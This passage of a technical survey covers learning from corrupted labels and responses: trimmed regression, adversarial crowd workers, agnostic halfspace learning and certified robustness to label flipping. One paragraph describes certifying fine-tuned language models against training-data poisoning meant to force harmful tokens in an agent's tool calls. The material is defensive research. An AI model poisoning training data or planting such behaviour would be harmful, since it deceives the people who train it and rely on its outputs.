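Another approach is to discard the responses that fit worst. Legendre recommended this in 1805, in his work on least squares. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, analysed an iterative version:

1. Fit a line to all the examples by least squares.
2. Compute each example's error under this line.
3. Keep the share $1-\beta$ of the examples with the smallest errors, where $\beta$ is at least the share of corrupted responses.
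4. Fit the line again to these examples only, and return to step 2 until the errors on the kept examples are close to zero.

On the ten responses above, the first fit is the mean, 11.6. The correct responses are off by 9.6 and the corrupted ones by 38.4. Keeping the eight responses with the smallest errors removes both corrupted ones, and the second fit is exactly 2.

With the misleading example at $x = 10$, trimming fails. The first slope is 0.08, which leaves an error of 0.92 on each correct example and only 0.83 on the corrupted one. The program therefore discards a correct example, and the next slope is slightly worse. Trying every set of nine examples would find the one that a slope of 1 fits perfectly. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) reports that this exact version of trimming has a breakdown point of one half in linear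 regression. In general, however, no efficient method can compute it.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that iterative trimming recovers the true rule exactly if the correct responses contain no other noise and

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\frac{\Lambda_\beta}{\lambda_{1-\beta}} < 1$$

With one feature, $\Lambda_\beta$ is the largest sum of $x^2$ over any share $\beta$ of the examples, and $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is the smallest sum over any share $1-\beta$. With several features, the sums must satisfy a similar condition in every direction. The condition prevents any small group of examples from dominating the fit. In each round, the overall size of the corruptions among the kept examples is multiplied by at most the factor on the left. That factor is 0.60 for the ten responses, where $x$ is always 1 and $\beta$ is 20%, and 27 in the failed example.

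For Gaussian features, the theorem covers corruption of up to 1/65 of the responses, or about 1.5%. This bound is cautious, and the method also worked in experiments with about 40% of the responses corrupted. Shen and Sanghavi show that if the correct responses also contain ordinary measurement noise, iterative trimming gets close to the true rule but doesn't converge to it as the amount of data grows.

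### An adversary who cannot see the data

Bhatia and colleagues let the adversary see all the features and correct responses before it acts. Such an adaptive adversary can defeat any estimator once it controls half of the responses, because it can make them follow a different line. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* that even with a smaller share $a$, it can keep the error at around $a\sigma$ or higher, where $\sigma$ is the size of the ordinary noise. The error then cannot shrink to zero as the data grows, so no estimator is consistent.

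An oblivious adversary has to fix its corruptions before seeing the data, and then consistent estimation is possible even if nearly all responses are corrupted. To see why, take one feature that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and write the response as $y = wx + b$, where $b$ is the corruption. Dividing by $x$ gives

$$\frac{y}{x} = w + \frac{b}{x}$$

Because the adversary chose $b$ without knowing the sign of $x$, the corrupted ratios fall above and below $w$ equally often. The uncorrupted ratios all equal $w$, so with enough data the median ratio is close to $w$, even if 99% of the responses are corrupted. An adaptive adversary would give $b$ the same sign as $x$ and push every corrupted ratio upwards.

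For several Gaussian features, d'Orsi and colleagues take such a median for each feature, subtract the resulting predictions from the responses, and repeat with fresh data. They also prove that minimising the Huber loss gives a squared error of order

$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2 n}$$

for $d$ features and $n$ examples, where $\alpha$ is the share of responses with only small errors. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If only 1% of the responses are usable, it takes 10,000 times as many examples to get the same guarantee as when all of them are.

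If the corruptions are random and symmetric, the result doesn't require Gaussian features, as long as no small group of examples dominates any direction. The example with $x = 10$ violates this condition because it accounts for 92% of the sum of squares. Symmetry also matters, because an adversary who adds 48 to six of ten responses of 2 changes their median to 50, whether or not the adversary saw the responses first.

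Suggala and colleagues get a similar result by trimming. A fixed cutoff can get stuck when most responses are corrupted, so their method adapts the cutoff in each round and adds some randomness. In theory it tolerates corruption in all but about $n/\log\log n$ of the responses. But $\log\log n$ is only 2.6 for a million examples, so real datasets are too small for the method to tolerate corruption in nearly all responses. They suggest fraudulent clicks and ratings as applications, but the result assumes that the adversary ignores the features, and a fraudster who picks which products to promote doesn't. Measurement errors with occasional extreme values fit the assumption better.

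*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) uses "oblivious" in a weaker sense. The adversary must commit to a plan before seeing the sample, but the plan may depend on each example's features. Seeing the sample first would give the adversary little extra power, because the learner can collect a much larger dataset and train on a random part of it that the adversary can't predict. For label flips, the proof has the learner collect on the order of $n^4$ examples instead of $n$, or roughly a trillion for an algorithm that needs 1,000.

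### Linear classifiers and the cost of computing

Agnostic learning applies this worst-case view to classification by making no assumption about where the labels came from. The learner has to return a classifier whose disagreement rate with the labels is at most $\text{opt} + \epsilon$, where opt is the lowest rate of any candidate. If the adversary flipped a share $e$ of the labels and the true rule is a candidate, opt is at most $e$, and the classifier differs from the true rule on at most $2e + \epsilon$ of the examples.

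For linear classifiers, the difficulty is finding such a classifier in reasonable time. This is easy if opt is zero. But Tiegel (2022) proves in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even when some linear classifier is right on all but a vanishing share of examples. The proof also covers algorithms that may output classifiers that aren't linear, which most earlier proofs from worst-case assumptions like this one did not.

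The proof places the data in thin parallel layers with alternating labels. Someone who knows the direction of the layers can separate nearly all of them with a polynomial, which is a linear classifier if products of the original features are included as features. An efficient algorithm that isn't given the direction can't distinguish the data from a Gaussian cloud with random labels. Daniely had already proved the same hardness result from an assumption about random logic problems, so the result doesn't depend on lattice assumptions alone.

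Assumptions about the inputs make the problem easier. A margin around the true boundary helps much less than it does under Massart noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the best agnostic methods for data with a margin take exponentially more time and data as the margin or the permitted excess error shrinks. Assuming a particular distribution achieves more:

| Distribution of the inputs | Guaranteed disagreement rate | Running time with $d$ features |
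|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt + ε | $d^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Gaussian | (1 + μ) opt + ε | Polynomial for any fixed μ > 0 |
| Log-concave | C · opt + ε, for some constant C | Polynomial |
| Uniform over strings of yes/no features | About opt^(1/25) + ε | Polynomial |

Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian distribution and uniform distributions over convex shapes. With 100 features and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the running time in the first row is about $100^{100}$ steps, ignoring constants. Tiegel proves that little improvement is possible under the same lattice assumption. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that even if the boundary has to pass through the centre of the data, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an excess error that shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$.

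The method behind the first row fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the absolute error, then uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. It works for any kind of rule that a low-degree polynomial can approximate, but the number of coefficients grows as $d$ to the power of the degree. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, March 2026) reduced the degree that suffices for general rules from order $1/\epsilon^4$ to about $1/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon$ = 0.1, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, before constants and a factor for the complexity of the rule's boundary.

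A single forged input can ruin this method, because a polynomial takes huge values far from the centre of the data. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) solves this by filtering the inputs first. Its algorithm looks for polynomials whose average on the data is much larger than the assumed distribution allows, removes the points where those polynomials are largest, and repeats. It then fits the labels as before. The error is at most $2e + \epsilon$, which matches the limit for nasty noise.

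With stronger conditions on the rule, the approach works even when forged examples outnumber genuine ones. If a dataset has 1,000 genuine and 1,000 forged examples, and some candidate fits all but 100 of the 2,000, the approach guarantees an error of at most 100/1,000, or 10%, plus $\epsilon$. In general, no learner can guarantee an error below half of that.

Until November 2026, the log-concave row was complete only for boundaries through the centre. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) extended it to all linear classifiers. The obstacle had been rare classes. If 1% of scans are malignant and the adversary flips 0.1% of all labels, all of them on malignant scans, then 10% of that class is mislabelled. A program that concentrates on the malignant scans therefore has to handle a hundred times the overall noise rate.

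Zheng's algorithm estimates the average and spread of the rare class with methods that resist outliers. It uses these estimates to select a slice of the data several times as large as the class, then learns a boundary within that slice. Zheng proves that the boundary's error on the whole dataset is at most a constant $C$ times the product of its error within the slice and the rare class's share of the data. Multiplying by that share cancels the hundredfold increase. But $C$ could be large, and if $C \cdot \text{opt}$ exceeds 1%, the algorithm isn't guaranteed to do better than calling every scan benign.

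Yes/no features are harder because the proofs for Gaussian and log-concave inputs rely on the data being spread smoothly around the boundary. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm in this setting whose error is a power of opt, and which also tolerates forged inputs. The advance is purely theoretical so far because the exponent is 1/25. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is better than guessing only if opt is below about one in 30 million.

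### Rare examples look like errors

Trimming also works with classification losses, and a later section covers its use in deep networks. But a high loss can mean that an example is unusual rather than mislabelled. Suppose that 1,000 scans include 40 tumours of a rare kind that looks benign, all correctly labelled, and 40 benign scans wrongly labelled as malignant. Early in training, the model gives all 80 a 3% chance of being malignant, so each has a cross-entropy loss of 3.5. A program that discards the 80 scans with the highest loss removes every rare tumour along with the errors. The next model is trained without any tumours of that kind, so their loss stays high and they are never put back in the training set. The model misses every patient with the rare tumour, even if it fits the remaining 920 labels perfectly.

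Shen and Sanghavi prove a version of this for regression. Suppose a dataset mixes groups that follow different linear rules, and the program keeps fewer examples than one group contains. If trimming starts close enough to that group's rule, it moves towards that rule and discards most examples from the other groups, even though every discarded response may have been correct for its own group.

A better algorithm can't remove this risk entirely. An adversary who can flip 4% of the labels could have made 40 benign scans look like a rare kind of tumour, so features and labels alone can't show whether the tumours are real. Having an expert check the 80 suspicious scans would settle the question.

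## What if most of the workers are adversarial?

If at most half of the workers are reliable and the rest collude, collecting more labels doesn't reveal the truth. Suppose 100 of 400 workers are honest and the other 300 form three teams of 100. Each team shuffles the list of scans differently, then labels each scan as an honest worker would label the scan that took its place. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this attack to show that agreement alone can't identify the honest workers. Members of each team agree with one another, and call scans malignant, as often as honest workers do. Hiring 4,000 more workers from the same pool would enlarge all four groups equally. The features of the scans don't identify the honest workers either if each team follows a wrong rule as simple as the right one.

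### A short list, or a few trusted labels

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two ways to learn when most of the data may be adversarial. In list-decodable learning, which the paper credits to Balcan and colleagues, the program returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. In semi-verified learning, it returns a single answer but also receives a few data points known to be genuine.

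If a share $a$ of the data is genuine, the list can often be about $1/a$ answers long (four in the example), because at most $1/a$ separate groups of that size can exist. Adversaries who answer almost like the honest workers may end up in the honest group, but they can then shift its answer only slightly. Those who answer very differently form groups of their own.

A few trusted labels are enough to choose from the list. Suppose one of the four answers is exactly right and each of the others is wrong on at least 10% of scans. A wrong answer matches all $t$ randomly chosen trusted labels with probability at most $0.9^t$, so 39 trusted labels eliminate all three wrong answers with 95% confidence. A list of 40 answers requires 64. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

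One can also use a semi-verified method to produce a list of answers. If the method needs $k$ trusted points, the program draws $k$ points from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were trusted, and adds the answer to the list. After roughly $(1/a)^k$ such draws, at least one has probably contained only genuine points.

Charikar and colleagues' guarantees are useful for some problems and nearly useless for others. Their program for estimating an average returns on the order of $1/a$ candidates, one of which is within about $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/a)/a}$ of the truth, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the genuine data in every direction. For linear classification, their general bound on the excess loss is of order $1/\sqrt a$, which is at least 1. A model that gives every example a 50% chance has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.69.

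The error in the list also limits how much trusted data can help. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in semi-verified results typically depends on $a$ but not on the number of clean samples. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, earlier methods achieved an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/a)}$ at best, and no list of length polynomial in $1/a$ can do better.

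Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can reach any error $\epsilon$. The length it takes is

$$L = \exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\log^2(1/a)}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

and doesn't depend on the number of features. Choosing from this list takes on the order of $\log L/\epsilon^2$ trusted points. With $a = 1/4$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and constants ignored, the list has about 2,000 candidates, and 31 trusted points are enough to choose one. With 1,000 features, averaging trusted points alone would take about 4,000 of them to reach the same error.

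This advance is theoretical so far. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the list would have about $10^{83}$ candidates, and the algorithm needs more than $e^L$ untrusted points. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features only if $a$ and $\epsilon$ are fixed. The result also covers only averages of Gaussian data, not classifiers.

### Rating with an unreliable majority

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the idea of groups to workers who rate items. For example, 10,000 students in an online course might grade one another's essays, and many might collude to inflate their grades. The manager, here the teacher, wants to find the best share $\beta$ of the essays but can grade only a few. Test questions with known answers would help little, because essays have no answer key.

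Each student grades a small random selection of the essays. If everyone grades 20 of the 10,000 essays, two students have on average 0.04 essays in common, which is too few to compare students in pairs. The program instead looks for structure in the whole table of grades $\tilde A$, which has $n$ rows for the students, $m$ columns for the essays, and zeros for missing grades.

Now imagine a complete table that marks each student's favourite essays, a share $\beta$ of the total, with a 1 and all others with a 0. Reliable students roughly agree on the ranking, so their rows are nearly identical. A table made up of a few groups of identical rows has low rank. The program therefore looks for a table $M$ that fits the observed grades and has approximately low rank:

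$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}M_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le\beta m,\quad \|M\|_*\le\frac{2}{a\epsilon}\sqrt{a\beta nm}$$

The sum is larger when the essays selected in each row are ones that the student graded highly. The second constraint limits each row's selection to a share $\beta$ of the essays. Without this limit, a spammer who gives top grades to half of the essays would have more influence than an honest student who gives them to a tenth.

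The last constraint limits the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which replaces rank because a program can optimise it efficiently. This is the only constraint that connects different rows, so hostile students can affect the honest rows only through it. The main step in the proof shows that this influence is small. The limit must be loose enough to allow rival groups, since the hostile students could make about $1/a$ shuffled copies of the honest answers.

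The manager then grades a random selection of essays. The program scores each row of $M$ by the manager's grades for the essays selected in that row, averages the $an$ rows with the highest scores, and converts the average into a definite set of essays. The manager grades last, so the adversaries can't adapt to the manager's choices.

With as many essays as students, the chosen essays are on average at most $\epsilon$ worse than the true best (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 99% probability, if the workloads are of order

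$$\frac{1}{\beta a^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{grades per student} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log(1/(a\beta\epsilon))}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{grades by the manager}$$

Neither number grows with the size of the course. The manager only has to compare a few large groups, whose number depends on $a$. The precision of each comparison depends on the sample size, as in an opinion poll, not on the number of essays. For the students, the unknowns are each student's group and each group's opinion of each essay. When there are as many essays as students, doubling the size of the course doubles both these unknowns and the number of grades. If there are ten times as many essays as students, each student has to grade ten times as many.

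The students' workload can still be very large. For $a = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the formulas give about 20,000 grades per student and 160 by the manager, ignoring constant factors. The manager's workload is close to the minimum possible, at least when $a$ is no larger than $\beta$, but the students' is probably far above it. Steinhardt and colleagues hope for a bound of order $\log(1/a)/(\min(a,\beta)\,\epsilon^2)$, which would be about 57 grades per student.

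Reliable students may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they make independent errors and agree, on average, when the manager considers one essay much better than another. The guarantee weakens if their grades barely reflect quality. For example, if essays are either good or bad and each reliable student's grade is right 60% of the time, the permitted shortfall is $6\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$.

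With far more workers, an even smaller honest minority is enough. In *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), each item has a yes/no value and each worker rates a random set of $r$ items. If $r = 2$ and honest workers make no mistakes, each pair of items has four possible answer patterns, and adversaries can hide the true one only by making all four equally common. When more than a quarter of the workers are honest, the true pattern always makes up more than 25% of the answers, so some other pattern makes up less than 25% and the program can rule it out. Combining these exclusions across all the pairs leaves a limited number of clearly different solutions, and a fixed number of trusted values is enough to choose between them.

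If honest workers err at rate $p$, the condition is

$$a > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

With ten ratings per worker, the threshold is one honest worker in 1,024 when $p = 0$ and one in 357 when $p$ is 10%. At that threshold, adversaries can make the untrusted data completely uninformative. However, nearly every set of $r$ items needs its own workers, so the number of workers grows as $m^r$ for $m$ items. For 1,000 items, that is about a million workers at $r = 2$ and $10^{30}$ at $r = 10$.

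### Dismissing workers with trusted labels

If many workers label the same example, the size of the majority contains useful information even when most of them are hostile. Zeng and Shen assume that a share $a$ of the workers are reliable, with an error rate of at most $\eta$ on every example, and that the others answer however they like. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, $a$ is 40% and $\eta$ is 2%. On a given scan, the 600 adversaries and about 8 of the reliable workers may give the wrong answer. A majority of more than 608 must therefore be right. In general, the threshold is a share of

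$$1-(1-\eta)a$$

If the majority is smaller than this, at least 392 workers are on each side. The program then asks a trusted expert for the label and dismisses everyone who got it wrong. This removes at least 392 workers, of whom only about 8 are reliable, and leaves a pool in which at least 64% are reliable. The adversaries can therefore either answer wrongly together, which creates a visible split and gets them dismissed, or answer correctly, which produces correct labels.

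In practice, the program polls only a sample of the workers for each example, so it must allow for chance. It accepts a majority only if it makes up at least $1-(1-\eta)a/4$ of the workers polled, or 90.2% here. The proof guarantees that each trusted label removes at least $(1-\eta)a/8$ of the workers, or 4.9%. At this slower pace, the first trusted label raises the reliable share from 40% to 41.2%, and it takes 13 trusted labels to raise it above 70%. From then on, the program uses the majority vote.

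Each round may also remove a share $\eta$ of the reliable workers. Their share of the pool grows only if the whole pool shrinks faster than that, so $\eta$ must be less than $(1-\eta)a/8$. Since $\eta$ is below one half, it is enough that

$$\eta < \frac{a}{16}$$

This condition is strict. At $a$ = 40%, reliable workers may err on at most 2.5% of labels, even for blurry scans, whereas the workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 erred on about 18%. Much of the strictness comes from the safety margins for sampling. If the program could observe the exact majority among all workers, the same argument would allow error rates up to $a/(1+a)$, or 29%.

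An earlier method by Awasthi and colleagues required the reliable workers to be perfect, so that no trusted label could lead to their removal. Zeng and Shen show that removing some reliable workers is harmless as long as more adversaries are removed. Both methods limit the number of labels they need by training three classifiers in turn. The second focuses on examples that the first gets wrong, the third on examples where the first two disagree, and the final answer is the majority vote of all three. Each classifier can then be fairly inaccurate, and the total number of labels is only a constant multiple of what clean data would require. The constant grows at least as fast as $1/a^2$.

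Zeng and Shen also describe a version in which workers mostly judge which of two examples is more likely to be positive. After sorting 1,000 scans this way, the program can find the boundary between the classes by binary search, which requires majority votes on only about ten scans. The comparisons go through the same kind of pruning.

The guarantee assumes that a fixed rule determines every true class and that adversaries can't alter the examples. The model also assumes that an adversary's chance of answering wrongly depends only on the example. It doesn't cover workers who discover which scans serve as tests and answer only those correctly.

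### When most workers are honestly wrong

A majority can also be wrong without being adversarial. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking each person to predict how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

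Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People know these two rates but not which case is true, so they predict that the share saying yes will be between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 60%. That is lower than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual share would be 90%, and "yes" would be surprisingly popular.

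Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and identical confidence levels but different correct answers.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split of votes. The art questions show that a majority vote can be less accurate than a typical voter. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote of professionals was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge repeatedly.

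The method requires no trusted labels, but *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that it assumes people report their answers and predictions honestly. Suppose 60% of workers call a malignant scan benign and predict that nobody else will. If the honest 40% predict an even split, the average prediction for "benign" is 20%. The actual share is 60%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues warn about this kind of dishonesty and suggest paying people by a scoring rule that rewards honest predictions. That wouldn't deter someone who gains more from a corrupted dataset than from the payment.

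In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) find that the method also offers no advantage for language models. Instead of asking models for predictions, they use past answers to estimate how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives a certain answer. They prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under this method. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the shared errors that Kohli measured among nine judges. The proof also assumes that every model does at least as well as chance and that errors are independent, which leaves little bias to correct. In their experiments, however, an inverted version of the rule outperformed majority voting.

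### Can statistics expose hostile workers?

Most tests of detection methods use simulated adversaries. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated two-class questions with 40 ordinary workers who were right about 60% of the time, 5 known experts at 85%, and up to 40 adversaries at 15%. The methods it tested estimated each worker's accuracy from past agreement with the consensus. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, though results varied much more between runs as the number of adversaries grew. A vote weighted by past agreement did worse than a plain majority vote once adversaries reached about 30%. Its weights can't be negative, so it never reverses an adversary's answers, and an adversary who sways the consensus gains weight.

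With 35% adversaries, the pool's average accuracy is already below one half. The successful methods probably benefited from the experts, whom they consulted when the other workers' answers left too much doubt. The adversaries in this simulation never formed a majority and didn't coordinate their answers.

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) tested a method for detecting colluding workers, including cases where colluders were the majority. The method starts from a table of how often each pair of workers agrees. In a task with three classes, if honest workers err independently, nine numbers per worker are enough to explain all their agreements. Colluders agree with one another in ways that don't fit this pattern. The method uses this difference to split the workers into two groups, but it needs an honest majority or one trusted worker to tell which group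 is honest.

In one simulation with 60 workers, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method quickly fell to about 50%, while that of majority voting fell more gradually. With one trusted worker, the new method was more accurate than the other methods at most proportions of adversaries and identified nearly all of the adversaries. Results were similar on six real datasets in which some workers' answers were replaced with simulated attacks.

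Subtle attacks were harder to detect. When the adversaries imitated honest workers on most items and coordinated on only a few, the program put everyone in one group and found no adversaries. On some real datasets, its accuracy also dipped when 10% of the workers were adversarial. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it assumes that adversaries can't see the honest workers' answers. It also requires more honest workers than the square of the number of classes, or more than 100 for ten classes.

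## Can a trained model be certified against a given number of flipped labels?

Some of a model's predictions can be certified. A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if the model were retrained after an adversary changed any $r$ or fewer of the training labels. A hospital might learn that its model would still classify a certain scan as benign if it were retrained with any 100 of its 10,000 labels changed. The guarantees in the previous two sections mostly limit average error, so they don't rule out that an adversary has changed the prediction for one patient.

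A stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every scan benign, whatever its training labels, has an unlimited certificate for each scan. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at $r$ flips, which is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for at least $r$ flips.

A certificate for $r$ flips covers up to $r$ changes to the labels on file, whether or not those labels are correct. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the most common kind of certificate doesn't assume clean training data. If an adversary has already flipped $r$ or fewer labels, the certificate proves that the original labels would have led to the same prediction. The annotators' mistakes are in both versions of the data, so the certificate doesn't protect against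 them. It also doesn't remove the limit on accuracy that applies when two rules fit the data equally well.

### Limiting each flip to one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) sorts the training images by their pixel values and deals them out into $k$ parts. This doesn't depend on the labels, so a flip can't move an image to another part. One model is trained on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produces the same model, and the models vote. Each flip changes the labels of one part and therefore at most one vote.

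Suppose that 620 of 1,000 models vote "truck", 300 vote "car" and the rest vote for other classes. The worst a flip can do is to move a vote from "truck" to "car", which shrinks the lead of 320 by two. After 159 flips the vote is 461 to 459, and the 160th makes it a tie. The certificate is therefore 159 flips, or 160 if ties go to "truck". In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, it is

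$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With several rivals, one takes the smallest result.)

The certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so a large one takes many models. With 1,000 models, each gets only 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When Levine and Feizi trained networks from scratch on parts of this size, the vote was right on just 44.5% of test images. But an adversary who changes only labels leaves the images intact, so all the models can share features that a network has learned from the whole set of images without labels. This made the method practical:

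| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

The 392 flips are 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels. On the easier task of telling the digit 1 from 7, a specialised version certified every correct prediction, which made up 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. This is probably possible because the two digits form separate groups even without labels, so labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

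Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) used 843 training labels from Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. Splitting them among 80 models left each with about ten labels for seven classes, and accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. The paper's remedy spreads each part's labels along the citation links, trains a model on the result, and adds the model's most confident predictions as further labels. Since each part uses only its own labels, a flip still affects just one vote. Accuracy returned to between 70% and 80% on most datasets. The method assumes that linked papers usually belong to the same class.

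Ghitu and Wicker extend the vote to language models, which they fine-tune on separate parts of a dataset. The models vote on each token (a word or part of a word). Changing one token alters the context for all the later ones, so it is hard to prove that a whole answer would stay the same. It is often enough to rule out a particular harmful answer, and forcing that answer usually takes more changes to the training data than just altering the original one. Suppose that 60 of 90 models vote for one token, 30 for a second and none for a harmful third. Changing 16 training examples could make the second token win, but the third would need at least 31. In tests on an AI agent's calls to other software, the certificates covered changes in up to 0.5% of the training data.

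### Adding noise on purpose

Another approach deliberately flips labels at random. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020), the final prediction is the one that wins most often if each training label flips with probability $q$ before training. Random flips blur the adversary's changes. At $q$ = 30%, a label that the adversary has reversed still returns to its original value 30% of the time. If the winning class has a share $p$ of the outcomes, no change to $r$ labels can alter the prediction in a two-class task as long as

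$$r \leq \frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

At $q$ = 30% and $p$ = 99%, this certifies only four flips. A tighter but slower calculation certifies about twice as many. To certify 100 flips, the losing class could win on at most about one in $10^{30}$ of the randomly relabelled datasets, and nobody could establish such a small probability by training models on a sample of those datasets.

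Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier that minimises squared error on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. When the labels are flipped at random, the prediction becomes a sum of independent random terms, and a standard formula, the Chernoff bound, gives an upper limit on the probability of the losing class. The program doesn't have to draw random labels, so the certificate holds with certainty. This method doesn't work for a deep network trained in the usual way, because the labels also affect its features.

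More noise makes each adversarial flip matter less but also brings the vote closer to a tie. On CIFAR-10, the best compromise was $q$ = 12%, which gave a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 flips. Partition aggregation later raised this to 392 flips, using features learned by the same method.

Smoothing can also cover adversaries who alter the images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports certificates for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart when up to 3.5% of the training set is changed. Certified accuracy was still above 45% with 2% changed, while an earlier method gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5%. However, a classifier that always answers "1" would be right about half the time on this task, whatever the adversary did.

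### Computing the exact number of flips

Partition aggregation and smoothing give lower bounds, so a prediction may withstand many more flips than its certificate covers. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, compute the exact answer for extremely wide neural networks. As the layers of a network get wider, its training becomes equivalent to that of a simpler model, a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between examples, the neural tangent kernel. With labels $\tilde y_i$ of +1 or −1, the prediction for a test example is the sign of

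$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde y_i\,Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the similarity between training example $i$ and the test example, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a fixed limit $C$.

Certification is difficult because retraining on different labels also changes the weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training process with the equations that its solution must satisfy. They then rewrite the search for the most harmful labels as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the worst allowed set of flips leaves the sign of the model's output unchanged, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solution contains flips that would change the prediction.

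Such programs can take exponentially long to solve, and this one has three yes/no variables per label. The experiments therefore used only 10 or 20 labels per class. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labels, the most robust network had a certified accuracy of 79% against one flip, compared with 23% for a network that ignored the citation links. At four flips, none of the networks had any certified predictions.

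These figures are for an adversary who can choose a new set of flips for each test paper. In practice, a model is usually trained only once, so the adversary must use the same flips for every target. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed how many predictions an adversary can change at once under this restriction. At four flips, more than 40% of predictions, right or wrong, stayed the same for every network they compared.

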